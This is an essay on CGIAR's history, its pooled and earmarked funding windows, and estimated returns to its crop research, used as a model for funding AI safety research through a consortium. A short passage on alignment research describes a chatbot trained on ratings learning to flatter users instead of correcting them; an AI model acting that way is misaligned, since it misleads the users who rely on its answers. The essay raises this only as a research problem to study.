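# What CGIAR's record teaches about funding AI safety research through an international consortium

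## What is CGIAR, and why compare it with AI safety research?

CGIAR is a partnership of governments, development banks and foundations that has funded research for farmers in developing countries since 1971. The letters once stood for the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. Its members finance 15 research centres, each with its own board, staff and budget. The centres breed crops such as rice, wheat, maize and potatoes, keep large seed collections, and study livestock, fish, forests, water and food policy. They make the results freely available.

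Dozens of donors have supported one body of science together through CGIAR for more than fifty years, which makes it a useful case for asking whether a consortium of many donors could also finance AI safety research. The comparison depends a good deal on what kind of consortium CGIAR was, because it had no common fund for about its first forty years.

### The first four centres

CGIAR grew out of work on wheat in Mexico. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, started a programme there to raise harvests of beans, maize, wheat and potatoes. Norman Borlaug and his colleagues bred wheat with dwarfing genes from Japan. Its short, stiff stems stayed upright under heavy heads of grain, where taller plants fell over, so farmers could use fertiliser to grow more grain. Farmers received the new varieties in the early 1960s, and Mexican wheat yields doubled within seven years.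 This figure comes from *The CGIAR at 40* (2012), a history that CGIAR commissioned from Selçuk Özgediz, who had observed it as an insider for 27 years. His account is friendly but frank about the organisation's troubles.

Rockefeller wanted to do the same for rice in Asia but did not have the money. It first planned to build an institute and have the region's rice-growing countries pay the running costs, but the countries did not like the idea. A second philanthropy, the Ford Foundation, then helped fund the institute. Özgediz attributes this partly to the friendship between George Harrar of Rockefeller and Forrest Hill of Ford, who had got to know each other on their daily train into New York. Ford provided the capital, Rockefeller supplied the scientists and paid the operating costs, and the International Rice Research Institute was founded in the Philippines in 1960. It released its first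 high-yielding variety, IR8, in 1966. Within five years, high-yielding varieties covered 43 percent of the rice land in the Philippines and 10 percent in India.

The wheat and maize programme in Mexico became a centre of the same kind in 1966. A year later the two foundations set up centres in Nigeria and Colombia to work on the crops of the African and American tropics.

By then the centres cost more than their founders could pay. The two foundations were each giving $3 million a year, but the four centres' core budgets came to $10 million in 1971 and were forecast to reach $16 million in 1975. If the foundations had kept their giving steady, the gap would have grown from $4 million to $10 million.

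### The bargain of 1971

In the spring of 1969, the heads of the main aid agencies met at a Rockefeller conference in Bellagio, Italy. World Bank president Robert McNamara raised the possibility of a consortium. John Hannah, head of the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), said his government would consider paying up to a quarter of the total raised. That October, McNamara wrote to the heads of the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), proposing that the three agencies jointly organise "a consortium, an international research fund or some other institutional mechanism" to support the existing centres and create new ones.

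The agencies and the likely donors then spent more than a year arguing over who should lead and whether donors should pool their money. They decided against pooling. They also replaced the word "consortium" with "consultative group" because it sounded less like a commitment.

The group held its first formal meeting in Washington on 19 May 1971. Of the 28 delegations present, 17 joined: eight governments, two regional development banks, the Ford, Rockefeller and Kellogg foundations, a Canadian research agency, and the World Bank, FAO and UNDP as sponsors. An anniversary report by CGIAR (2011) gives the number as 18. According to the summary of proceedings issued the next month (CGIAR, 1971), $15 million was available for 1972, including up to $3 million from the World Bank.

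The members' agreement was very loose. Each donor decided how much to give and what to spend it on, with no quotas or cost-sharing formula. The centres kept their independence, on the theory that people close to the science should make the scientific decisions. The group had no legal existence, so the centres were the only legal entities in the arrangement. Most of the donors' delegates were not scientists, so they appointed a Technical Advisory Committee of experts, half from rich countries and half from developing ones, to advise them on which research to fund and how well the centres were doing it. The group made its decisions by discussion and consensus, without voting.

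Each centre drew up a programme and asked the group to fund it, but donors were free to ignore the group's approval. Two large donors made this workable because they were willing to follow the common plan. Through the 1970s USAID offered up to 25 percent of the agreed budget and the World Bank another 10 to 15 percent, so together they could provide as much as 40 percent. For many years the Bank also acted as donor of last resort, topping up centres that the others had left short. Some centres inflated their shortfalls to get more from the Bank, which eventually gave up the practice.

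Warren Baum, who wrote an earlier history of CGIAR, remarked that in other circumstances such an arrangement could have been "a recipe for failure". But donors liked it because they kept control of their money, and because the sponsoring agencies paid for the secretariats, so donors' contributions went straight to research. Annual investment in the centres rose from $21 million in 1972 to $141 million in 1980, without adjusting for the period's high inflation. It also helped that donors had already seen this kind of research succeed. Borlaug had won the Nobel Peace Prize the year before CGIAR's first meeting.

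CGIAR earned much of its reputation in its early years, when it had no common fund. Donors shared a plan and a panel of advisers, but each controlled its own money. Those years are therefore poor evidence for pooling money for AI safety research, and better evidence for a looser scheme like CGIAR's original one. CGIAR created a central fund only with the reforms of 2010 and 2011, and even then donors insisted on ways to direct their contributions.

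### Pooled and earmarked money

Pooled funding is money that donors give to a common fund, which allocates it by its own rules. Earmarked funding is money that a donor ties to a named centre, programme or project. Suppose a government has $10 million for crop research. If it pays the money into a fund whose governing body chooses between rice in Bangladesh and cassava in Nigeria, the funding is pooled. If its contract restricts the money to drought-tolerant maize at the centre in Mexico, the funding is earmarked.

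Donors can earmark money loosely or tightly. A donor who gives to one centre's general budget has earmarked the money for that centre, but the centre's scientists can still spend it as they think best. Several of CGIAR's early donors gave in this way. A contract for one project in one country over three years gives the scientists much less choice. Older accounts of CGIAR call gifts to a centre's general budget "unrestricted", and a reader who takes that to mean "pooled" will think the early system more centralised than it was.

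Donors now earmark most of CGIAR's money in some way. CGIAR's financial report for 2023 shows revenue of $870 million. Donors gave 37 percent of this directly to centres, outside the central trust fund, and sent another 24 percent through the fund to centres they had picked. Only 35 percent went either to the research portfolio as a whole or to programmes that donors chose, so the strictly pooled share must be below 35 percent.

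### CGIAR's present size

CGIAR's basic governing document, the System Framework, recognises 15 centres, each a separate legal entity with its own board. Other counts are lower. For example, the new board that CGIAR (2026) announced in June has seats for the chairs of 12 centre boards and six independent members. The funders have their own body, the CGIAR Council, which keeps the strategy under review. It was called the System Council until June.

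The combined budget was about $1 billion in 2024, less than 1 percent of annual world spending on agricultural research, according to *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (Fowler and Coffey, 2026). Fowler and Coffey both lead organisations that campaign for this research, but the proportion looks about right. *Food Will be More Affordable* (Pardey, Chan-Kang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that public and private spending on agricultural and food research worldwide was $109.9 billion in 2021, which would put the share at 0.9 percent. The share can only be given as "around 1 percent", however, because the world total is adjusted for price differences between countries and the $1 billion is not.

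Though small globally, CGIAR's budget is roughly as large as everything that governments and companies spend on such research in all low-income countries combined. On the same estimates, those countries also account for about 1 percent of the world total.

The budget has probably shrunk since 2024. Agri-Pulse's *Economists ring alarm bells on ag R&D landscape* reported that Philip Pardey, the lead economist on those estimates, said CGIAR's funding fell by around 25 percent in twelve months after USAID withdrew $180 million in support. The United States was the largest donor from 1971 to 1990, but it is not on CGIAR's list of voting Council members for January 2026, which includes the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, the European Commission, India and about a dozen other national funders.

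### Why set this beside AI safety research?

"AI safety research" here covers two kinds of work. The first is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. For instance, developers often train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to like being agreed with, so the chatbot can learn to flatter users instead of correcting them. An alignment researcher might change how raters score answers, retrain the model, give it a few hundred false statements, and count how often it still agrees.

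Evaluation research is about measuring what AI systems can do and how they behave, including dangerous abilities. Testers might place a model inside a sealed copy of a company's computer network, tell it to reach a protected file, and record how far it gets without help. Running such a test is often easier than working out whether the result would hold on a real network with people defending it, or for a model given better tools.

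AI safety research resembles crop research in who might pay for it and who gains from it. Governments, foundations and AI companies all have reasons to support safety research, but each has its own priorities and spending rules. McNamara faced a similar mix of potential funders in 1969, and he could not order any of them to contribute.

The benefits also cross borders. Semi-dwarf wheat from Mexico raised harvests in India and Pakistan, and a sound test for dangerous AI abilities would be as useful in Seoul as in London. Countries could use the test without helping to fund it, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay.

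Pardey and colleagues estimate that private companies now account for about half of the world's spending on agricultural research, but companies spend where they can earn the money back. Fowler and Coffey describe CGIAR's centres as working on the crops and problems of developing countries, which attract too little private investment. It is hard to build a business selling wheat seed to smallholders, for example, because they can save part of this year's harvest and sow it next year.

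The argument applies only partly to AI. A company has a strong reason to make its chatbot follow instructions, because customers will pay for that. It has much less reason to pay for a test that could delay its product, or to publish a safety method that rivals could use for free. The case for a consortium rests on this second kind of work, and is stronger the more of it there is.

CGIAR's history also shows what might go wrong, through four recurring problems. The first is earmarking, in which donors tied more and more of their money to projects they chose, leaving less for the long-term work that everything else depended on. The second is donor capture, the danger that a few large funders will steer research away from the stated mission and towards their own interests. The third is priority drift, in which goals gradually spread beyond the original purpose or beyond what the centres do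 well. CGIAR began with raising food production and now has a strategy with five "impact areas" that, by Fowler and Coffey's count, cover 13 separate concepts. The fourth is fragmentation, in which work is split among centres that compete for the same donors, duplicate one another's research and, being legally independent, can refuse coordination.

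## Did pooling money for crop research pay off?

Research at CGIAR's centres has very probably repaid its cost several times over. It is much harder to tell whether that return is due to joint funding, because most studies measure the value of new crop varieties and few examine how donors paid for them.

### The ten-to-one estimate

*The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of CGIAR's return, about $10 for every $1 spent. This is a benefit-cost ratio, the value of the benefits divided by the cost, so anything above 1 is a gain. Benefits from crop research arrive late, and economists value a future dollar less than a dollar now, so they reduce future sums by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. Alston and colleagues used 5 percent a year, after inflation.

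Suppose a centre spends $1 million on breeding a better bean, and farmers gain $1 million a year from it for thirty years, starting in the eleventh year. The gains add up to $30 million. Discounted at 5 percent a year, they are worth only $9.4 million on the day the centre spends the money, so the ratio of benefits to costs is 9.4.

Alston and colleagues gathered 115 studies containing 363 published estimates of the returns to CGIAR research. Most of the literature reports an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a project would just break even. Alston and colleagues distrust this measure because it assumes that farmers can reinvest their gains at the same high rate. They calculate that if the $4 billion the United States spent on public agricultural research in 2005 compounded at 50 percent a year, it would be worth more than 100 times the country's projected economy by 2040.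 They converted the estimates into benefit-cost ratios where they could and dropped studies that only predicted returns, which left 203 ratios from 78 studies.

The ratios run from 0.6 to 230. The median is 9.5, but a few enormous successes pull the mean up to 26.3. After adjusting for differences between the studies, Alston and colleagues predict a ratio of 12.0 for CGIAR, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9.0 to 15.8. The prediction drops to 6.7 if they leave out the highest fifth of the estimates. They conclude that the ratio is roughly 10 to 1, and generally between 5 and 15.

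The confidence interval is less reassuring than it looks, because it reflects how much the studies differ and doesn't account for any error they share. The study's sponsor, the Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, also had an interest in a high figure. It calls itself an advocacy organisation in its foreword to *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020), a summary of the findings. But the three economists also published a peer-reviewed version, *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (2022), and they raise most of the serious objections themselves.

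### Picking winners and sharing credit

Evaluators tend to study projects they already know went well. Only 22 percent of the CGIAR estimates cover a whole institution or programme. Crops account for 188 of the 203 ratios and livestock for one. Each ratio counts equally, regardless of the project's size.

One way around this is to compare the measured gains from a few big successes with the cost of everything CGIAR did, including the failures. Alston and colleagues did this with nine studies that each found benefits of more than $1 billion. The benefits came to $1,783 billion by 2020, while the centres cost $59.7 billion between 1960 and 2010. Both sums are in 2016 dollars and include 5 percent annual interest from when the money was spent or gained. They attributed half of the benefits to public research and the rest to other causes, such as extra fertiliser. They then credited CGIAR with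 half of the research share, which gives a ratio of benefits to costs of 7.5. Raitzer ran a similar test in 2003 and got ratios from 1.9 on his strictest assumptions to 17.3 on his loosest.

The equal split of credit between CGIAR and national programmes is a convention. Alston and colleagues say there is little evidence for it, since the national programmes outspend CGIAR by about 15 to 1. National breeders often cross a CGIAR centre's plants with local ones and adapt the result to their own conditions. The centre's plants also have ancestors, many of them from other breeding programmes. An evaluator who gives CGIAR full credit both for its own varieties and for every national variety with a CGIAR ancestor is inconsistent, because the first rule credits the final breeder and the second credits the source of the ancestor.

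If CGIAR produced just 3.3 percent of the total gain in the nine studies, that would cover its entire cost. National programmes outspent CGIAR 15 to 1, and dividing the gain from research in proportion to spending would give CGIAR 3.1 percent of the total, for a benefit-cost ratio just under 1. This pessimistic estimate ignores every benefit outside the nine studies and assumes that a dollar of national spending on livestock or forestry did as much for wheat yields as a dollar of wheat breeding. CGIAR's true share is probably well above 3 percent, though nobody knows whether it is 10 or 25 percent.

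The gains also come mostly from two cereals. Rice accounts for $1,346 billion of the total and wheat for $360 billion, together 96 percent. A single study of rice in South and Southeast Asia supplies about two thirds of the total. Without that study, CGIAR's benefits still exceed its costs, but the ratio falls from 7.5 to about 2.6, with the rice institute's budget still counted in the costs.

The published ratios may also be too high because some studies assume short delays or ignore what a country borrows from its neighbours. Research can take decades to reach farmers, and useful varieties cross borders, so these studies tend to credit local research with too much. Nin-Pratt and Magalhães allowed for longer delays and for borrowing in a 2018 study of national research in 71 countries, and found an average ratio of 4. Alston and colleagues suspect that these assumptions explain much of the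 difference from earlier, higher estimates.

### From hectares to dollars

The economists Keith Fuglie and Ruben Echeverría estimated how much land farmers had planted using CGIAR-related technologies, mostly improved crop varieties, and how much more each hectare produced as a result. According to CGIAR's *New report* (2024), which summarises their study, the technologies covered at least 221 million hectares in 92 countries by 2020. The benefit was $47 billion a year, or about $213 per hectare, and $1,334 billion in total since 1961. That total averages only $22 billion a year, so the $47 billion must describe recent years, when the varieties had spread furthest.

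Maize in sub-Saharan Africa shows how area and yield combine. Improved seed there adds an average of 429 kilograms per hectare, or 38.9 percent, according to CIMMYT's *Agricultural research adds billions of dollars to economy*, an article by CGIAR's maize and wheat centre. *Impact of CGIAR maize germplasm in sub-Saharan Africa* (2023) found that farmers in 18 countries were growing recent CGIAR-related varieties on 9.5 million hectares in 2015. If maize sells for $250 a tonne (an assumed price), the extra grain is worth:

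0.429 tonnes × $250 = $107 per hectare

$107 × 9.5 million hectares = about $1.0 billion a year

The maize study's own estimate of the gain is $1.1–1.6 billion. Farmers may also have to spend more to get the larger harvest, and if seed and fertiliser cost them an extra $30 per hectare, the gain falls to about $730 million.

The area figures are uncertain because researchers often get them by asking crop experts what farmers grow. Walker (2015) compared experts' estimates for African crops with surveys of farming households. Excluding two extreme cases, the survey figures were about seven-eighths as high as the experts' estimates, which would cut the $1.0 billion to about $890 million. The gap was wider for individual varieties. Experts estimated that the most popular ones covered an average of 24 percent of their crop's land, but the average in the surveys was 13 percent.

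Experts sometimes guess too low. In Bangladesh, surveys found more improved rice than the experts expected. It can also be hard to decide what counts as improved. One survey in Ghana put improved varieties at nearly 60 percent of the rice area and another at over 80 percent, because the researchers disagreed about whether Mandii, a popular variety, was improved or local.

Fuglie and Echeverría also drew on seed sales and DNA samples from farmers' fields, which should reduce such errors. The yield gain may be harder to estimate. Farmers who buy new seed often already have better land or more fertiliser, so a simple comparison with their neighbours' yields would overstate the seed's effect.

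The $47 billion, if accurate, is best read as the value of work that CGIAR and national programmes did together. In the maize study, a variety counts as CGIAR-related if it has known CGIAR parentage, whoever finished breeding it.

### The Green Revolution and its critics

Much of this value comes from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s, along with the fertiliser and irrigation that helped them grow well. Critics have argued since the 1970s that it made farming dependent on chemicals and favoured farmers who could afford them. Intensive farming can also pollute rivers and drain groundwater. A study that values the extra grain and subtracts the farmer's extra costs leaves out this damage, because the farmer does not pay for it.

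CGIAR's defenders reply that low yields damage the environment too, since farmers must then clear more land. Fowler and Coffey say in *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* that higher yields have saved millions of hectares from clearing. They add that the centres have since helped develop farming methods that use water more efficiently and protect the soil.

Some regional figures are consistent with the argument that better varieties save land. IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science, reports that yields in Latin America rose by 132 percent while the land in use shrank by 32 percent. In sub-Saharan Africa, yields rose by only 11 percent and farmers used 88 percent more land. The two regions differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for the argument. IAASTD also partly supports the critics, because it attributes only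 36 percent of Latin America's yield gain to improved varieties. The rest came from other inputs, including the fertiliser and water that worry them.

The dispute about who gained is largely about prices. Larger harvests make food cheaper, which helps the poor most because they spend so much of their income on it. But lower prices hurt farmers whose own harvests haven't grown. For example, two neighbours might each sell 2 tonnes of rice at $200 a tonne, earning $400. One then plants a new variety and harvests 2.6 tonnes, but so many other farmers do the same that the price falls to $180. The neighbour who switched now earns $468, while the other earns $360. CGIAR acknowledges that farmers who could not or would not adopt the new technologies may have lost income.

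Many of the farmers who missed out were in Africa. According to IAASTD, farmers in sub-Saharan Africa did not take up the improved varieties of the 1960s and 1970s. Some varieties lacked the taste or texture people wanted, or suited local conditions less well than traditional ones. Often the seed did not reach farmers. Adoption came later, and the share of area planted with improved varieties of ten African crops rose from 25 percent in 1998 to 44 percent in 2010, according to SPIA's *Adoption of Modern Varieties of Food Crops in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), a brief from CGIAR's panel on impact assessment.

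The ten-to-one ratio cannot settle this argument, because it gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it. Alston and colleagues did not measure effects on poverty. They argue that most of the benefit went to poor people because poor people grow and eat these crops. That is plausible for poor people as a group, but it does not mean that the second farmer benefited.

### What did the consortium add?

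The wheat and rice varieties that began the Green Revolution were developed before CGIAR existed, when Rockefeller and Ford provided most of the funding. Alston and colleagues include this period in their nine-study test, counting costs from 1960 and benefits from 1966. Some of the return they attribute to CGIAR therefore came from the two foundations, which picked good scientists and gave them time.

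Alston and colleagues stopped counting costs in 2010, just as CGIAR was setting up its central fund, so the 7.5 ratio is not a test of pooling in the strict sense. A good test may be many years away because crop research is slow to produce benefits.

The returns don't show an advantage for CGIAR's funding model either. The same statistical analysis that predicts a ratio of 12.0 for CGIAR predicts 9.9 for public research in and for developing countries outside CGIAR, and the difference is not statistically significant. National institutes, which answer mainly to one government, seem to have earned about the same return. The comparison is not clean, since the two groups worked together and each would have achieved less alone, but the small gap is still some evidence against the claim that a consortium makes research more productive.

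System-wide reviews might have helped here, but there were few. The World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2002) found a substantial literature on the centres' crop breeding, yet 17 years passed between CGIAR's second and third reviews of the whole system.

The foundations' search for money in the late 1960s is the best clue to what would have happened without a consortium. They had capped their support, and some of the founders thought the centres might finish their work within 20 or 25 years. They approached other donors one at a time, and progress was slow. USAID gave the rice institute $400,000 in 1968 but tied 80 percent of it to purchases from the United States. Canada's aid agency wanted to contribute, but its government refused because unsold Canadian wheat was piling up in storehouses. Requests to UNDP had produced nothing by early 1969. Without a consortium, the four centres would probably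 have survived, but with less money and less certainty about the next year's budget.

Steady funding matters because improved varieties lose their advantage over time. Rust fungi, for example, evolve to infect wheat that used to resist them, so breeders have to keep producing replacements. One of the nine large studies values resistance to leaf rust alone at $59 billion. CIMMYT reports that most wheat farmers in the area Fuglie and Echeverría studied now grow second- or third-generation improved varieties. Donors who left after the first success would have missed much of the benefit. A single patient funder could also have paid for this work, but the two foundations were already looking for others to share the cost.

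The consortium also paid for work on more crops and more problems. The centre in Nigeria helped control the cassava mealybug, an insect pest, in 27 African countries. The benefits began in 1982 and total $44 billion. But all the benefits in the nine studies, excluding those from rice and wheat, total only about $75 billion. Alston and colleagues credit CGIAR with a quarter of the benefits, and a quarter of $75 billion is less than a third of what CGIAR cost. The added crops brought gains to places that the first varieties had not reached, but they contributed little to the ten-to-one return. The evidence for later work outside crop breeding is even weaker.

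Genebanks are probably the best argument for sharing the cost. They store seeds and other plant material that breeders search for useful traits, such as resistance to a new disease. CGIAR's centres run 11 genebanks, which breeders anywhere can use. Somebody has to pay for storage every year, perhaps for decades before anyone needs a particular sample, and no single donor gets much of the benefit. But the value of the collections is hard to measure and mostly missing from the estimates of returns.

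A consortium also lets a small donor spread its risk. Suppose that one research project in ten succeeds, and that each success is worth many times what the nine failures cost. A government that can afford one project has a 90 percent chance of getting nothing. If it joins others to fund fifty, and the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is above 99 percent. A single funder rich enough to pay for all fifty gets the same protection without partners. Rockefeller and Ford already had some of this protection by 1967, because they funded four centres that worked on different crops.

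## Why did donors earmark their money, and what did that do to the research?

Genebanks and slow breeding work need money that donors haven't earmarked for something else. CGIAR's donors set up a common fund in 2010 partly to supply more of this money, but by 2015 they were choosing which programme or centre received more than three quarters of what they paid into it.

Each donor had sensible reasons for earmarking its money. The effect on the research is harder to judge, because donors can earmark most of a budget without disrupting the research plan, or seriously damage the plan by earmarking a small part.

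### Four routes for a dollar

Suppose a government wants to give CGIAR $100. Three of the ways it can do so go through the trust fund, for which the World Bank is trustee.

If the government chooses Window 1, it doesn't specify what its money is for. CGIAR's managers draft a budget, and the funders approve it in the Council. The 2026 budget, which CGIAR adopted in December 2025, first sets aside a fixed $26.5 million for the genebanks (CGIAR, 2025). Three support programmes, for training, digital tools and gender equality, then get the minimum they need to operate. Managers divide the rest among nine other programmes according to each one's projected share of CGIAR's impact in 2040, while avoiding sharp changes from year to year. Centres proposed about $400 million of work to the programmes for 2026, but the programmes had only $177 million.

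Through Window 2, the government picks the programme, and the programme's leaders decide how to use the money. The government can also pick a narrower "area of work" within the programme, but only for half of what it gives through Windows 1 and 2. A donor giving $10 million through these windows can therefore earmark at most $5 million for specific areas of work. Genebanks are exempt from the limit.

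A donor using Window 3 picks a centre, and the World Bank passes the money on. The donor and the centre usually have a side agreement about what the money is for, so nobody else has much say. Bilateral funding works nearly the same way, except that the donor pays the centre directly.

CGIAR takes a 2 percent charge, called the cost-sharing percentage, from funding on every route. The charge helps pay for managers, auditors, Council meetings and independent reviews of the science. The World Bank deducts it from money in the three windows. Centres are supposed to collect it on bilateral grants and send it on, but this has not always gone smoothly.

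The donors' original policy was to recalculate the charge for central services every year by dividing their cost by CGIAR's total income. But many grants last several years, and the centres wanted a rate they could write into contracts. In 2017 the centres' finance directors agreed to fix the charge at 2 percent for three years, and it has stayed there. Until 2019 it roughly covered the costs. In 2024 it raised $15.9 million, but central services cost $55.3 million, according to CGIAR's *Inception Report, Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (2025). The original formula would have required a charge of about 6.5 percent.

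Window 1 covers most of the difference. In the 2026 budget, donors give $104.1 million in untied money after the 2 percent charge, but only $84.5 million of it reaches the programmes. So if the government puts its $100 into Window 1, about $80 gets to a research programme. If it uses Window 2 or 3, $98 gets to the programme or centre it chose. Some of the extra $18 taken from Window 1 money pays for reviewers whose work helps every donor, including those who earmark and pay only the $2 charge.

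### Why donors earmark

The World Bank's representative on the 2025 working group called this a free-rider problem, and the problem extends well beyond the charge. A project to breed drought-tolerant maize depends on a genebank, laboratories and experienced staff. If other donors are already paying for those, a government gets more for its money by paying only for the project. But if every donor reasons this way, the genebank runs short of money.

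Donors also have to answer to people at home. An aid minister can show parliament a maize project in Kenya, with a budget and a photograph. Once pooled money reaches a centre, the centre's accounts no longer separate it by donor, which saves the scientists a great deal of bookkeeping but makes it much harder for the minister to show what a contribution to Window 1 bought.

Some donors have little choice about earmarking. When donors were designing the common fund, several pointed out that they could use money from forestry, health or social science budgets for CGIAR only if it went to work on those subjects. Others wanted to keep supporting particular centres for historical or geopolitical reasons.

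Donors also earmarked their money because they distrusted CGIAR's central management. At the working group's first meeting, CGIAR board member Celso Moretti mentioned "45 red flags" and said that CGIAR needed to fix its internal problems and give funders the information they asked for. The group concluded that better governance and more transparency could bring donors back to Window 1. Fowler and Coffey likewise argue in *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* that CGIAR's costly central structures make it harder to raise money.

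Distrust cannot fully explain the earmarking, because donors to the same organisation behaved very differently. Between 2011 and 2015, Britain, Sweden and Norway gave mainly through Window 1, while the United States, the Gates Foundation and Japan gave mainly through Window 3. In a self-assessment, CGIAR (2016) suggested that the first group were used to working through international bodies and had reasons to stay out of project management, while the second liked to be closely involved. If that is right, a better-run CGIAR would win over some donors but make little difference to others.

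### What the common fund changed

*Evolution of CGIAR Funding*, by Beintema and Echeverría, describes a long shift from flexible, general support for centres, which was typical of the early decades, to projects that often last less than three years. By 2010 only 34 percent of CGIAR's money was unrestricted.

The fund was meant to raise more money, make funding more predictable, and make it steadier, with a larger unrestricted share. The donors first planned a single pool, which became Window 1. They added Window 2 for those who needed to name a programme, and Window 3 for those who wanted to support a centre.

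The designers of Window 3 meant it to be temporary. They expected donors to use it for a centre's general budget while getting used to paying for programmes. Donors used it for contracted projects instead, and objected strongly whenever anyone suggested closing it. One advantage over bilateral funding was that donors who used Window 3 counted as contributors to the fund and could sit on its council.

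Jonathan Wadsworth, who wrote the 2016 self-assessment, credited the fund with only the first aim, though as executive secretary of that council he might have been expected to defend it. CGIAR's annual spending grew by 68 percent after the fund opened, reaching $1.1 billion in 2014, compared with 51 percent in the five years before. Wadsworth thought the fund had probably helped, but he had no evidence of what donors would have given without it.

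Windows 1 and 2 stayed at about a third of all CGIAR's money, including bilateral grants, the same share that unrestricted funding had made up before the reform. Within the fund, their share of receipts fell from 84 percent in 2011 to 44 percent in 2015, and Window 1's share fell from 66 to 22 percent. Spending through Window 3 rose from $16 million to $295 million.

The money did not become much more predictable either. Only about 40 percent of receipts came under agreements covering more than one year. The forecast at the start of 2013 was $402 million, but the fund received $652 million. A centre cannot hire a plant breeder with money it does not know is coming. In 2015, Windows 1 and 2 brought in $230 million instead of the expected $260 million. From 2012 on, the funders repeatedly discussed asking for pledges of three to five years but never reached a decision.

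Wadsworth pointed out that many of the same donors also paid into the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which severely restricts earmarking and raises far more of its money through long-term pledges than CGIAR does. Their domestic rules evidently allowed them to pool money for some purposes, but CGIAR made it easy to earmark instead, and they did.

Pooled funding then fell. Beintema and Echeverría found that by 2019 Windows 1 and 2 brought in less than half of what they had in 2014, adjusted for inflation, and that they averaged 27 percent of CGIAR's funding over 2011–2019. In 2021 the funders again promised "more, and more pooled funding" as their side of a "grand bargain" over reform, according to CGIAR's *Chairs Summary* (2021). The pooled share was back to 35 percent in 2023, and Fowler and Coffey still put it at about a third in June 2026.

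According to a note in the working group's minutes, only a third of this money was in Window 1, which would make the untied share about 11 percent of the total. According to CGIAR's *FMRG Update* (2024), the group that redesigned the funding model for 2025 had the task of increasing its "stability, predictability, and volume". The aims in 2010 were much the same.

### The pooled budget since 2025

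In December 2024, CGIAR (2024) planned on a pooled budget of $344 million for 2025 and hoped for as much as $442 million if every donor under discussion contributed. It also had a target of $2 billion a year from all sources by 2030. A year later, after the United States had withdrawn, the baseline for 2026 was $221.1 million.

That is half of the $442 million, but the $442 million was a hopeful estimate and this one is cautious. The pooled budget fell by 36 percent between the two cautious estimates. New money from donors, excluding sums carried over from earlier years, fell by a third, from $300.6 million to $201.7 million. The planners assumed donors would give $201.7 million again in 2027. When they drew up the 2026 budget, they had received only $30.6 million of that year's money, and donors had promised the rest with varying degrees of firmness.

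Donors had already earmarked $92.5 million of the $177 million available to programmes in 2026 for specific programmes. The genebanks kept their full $26.5 million. The main breeding programme's budget fell from the $51.8 million planned for 2025 to $21.6 million, a cut of 58 percent, while the programmes as a whole lost 39 percent. Nearly all the measured returns to CGIAR's research come from crop breeding. Breeders also receive money through Window 3 and bilateral grants, so their total loss may have been smaller.

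### When can the pool repair the plan?

The harm earmarks do depends on how they compare with what a planner would have chosen. Suppose the planner has $100 million and wants to spend $50 million on breeding, $30 million on climate projects and $20 million on genebanks. Donors have tied $15 million to breeding, $45 million to climate and $5 million to genebanks. The pool holds the remaining $35 million.

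Breeding is $35 million short of its target and genebanks are $15 million short, so the planner needs $50 million and has $35 million. She might decide to protect the genebanks:

| Programme | Target | Earmarked | From the pool | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | 50 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Climate projects | 30 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Genebanks | 20 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 35 | 100 |

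She could spread the shortage differently, but she cannot get rid of it. Climate projects have $15 million more than she wanted, and because the total is fixed, the other programmes must have $15 million less. The amount of money that the pool cannot put right is:

misallocation = sum over all programmes of max(0, earmark − target)

For each programme, the formula takes the amount by which earmarks exceed the target, or zero if they do not, and adds these amounts together. Here it gives 0 + 15 + 0 = 15. The formula assumes that the targets add up to the whole budget and that the planner cannot move earmarked money. The total is the best result she can achieve, and she could do worse by spending the pool badly.

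The formula does not include the share of money that donors earmark. If donors had tied $30 million to breeding, $30 million to climate and $5 million to genebanks, they would still have earmarked 65 percent, but the planner could have met every target. Narrow earmarks are more dangerous than broad ones. Suppose the $30 million for climate was meant for three projects of $10 million each, and donors tied $18 million to the first and nothing to the others. The climate programme as a whole would be under its target, but the first project would have $8 million too much. This is a good reason for CGIAR's limit on earmarking by area of work.

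The formula can be applied to Wadsworth's budget figures for 2011–2014. Funders approved $3.22 billion for 16 programmes but only $2.67 billion arrived, so each programme's target must be cut by 17 percent. No programme received more than this reduced target from Window 3 and bilateral grants. If only those two channels count as earmarked, the misallocation is zero, because a planner with full control of Windows 1 and 2 could have funded every programme at its reduced target.

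Nine programmes ended up above their reduced targets, by about $200 million in total, and seven ended up below. Wheat did worst. It received all the money it was due from Windows 1 and 2, but only 38 percent of what planners had expected from Window 3 and bilateral donors, and it finished with half its approved budget. The genebanks received 109 percent of their approved budget. Some of this excess may have been unavoidable, because donors had also chosen the programmes for their Window 2 money. But much of it probably arose because CGIAR's planners had set a separate pooled budget for each programme and did not increase wheat's when its other funding fell short.

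The approved budgets were not ideal targets either. Wadsworth thought they were based more on each centre's past funding than on how promising its research was.

A pooled fund can correct for earmarks only if it gives less to programmes that receive earmarked money and more to those that don't. The fund's original rules did this for Window 2 gifts. If a programme was due $40 million from the two windows and donors gave it $25 million through Window 2, Window 1 supplied the other $15 million. If a donor then added $5 million, the Window 1 payment dropped to $10 million and the programme was no better off. Donors, who wanted their gifts to make a difference, disliked this, as did the centres that had courted them. In the 2026 budget, planners still use Window 1 to fill gaps when they set the year's allocations, but a programme that later receives an unexpected Window 2 gift keeps it as extra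 money.

### Staff time, overheads and long experiments

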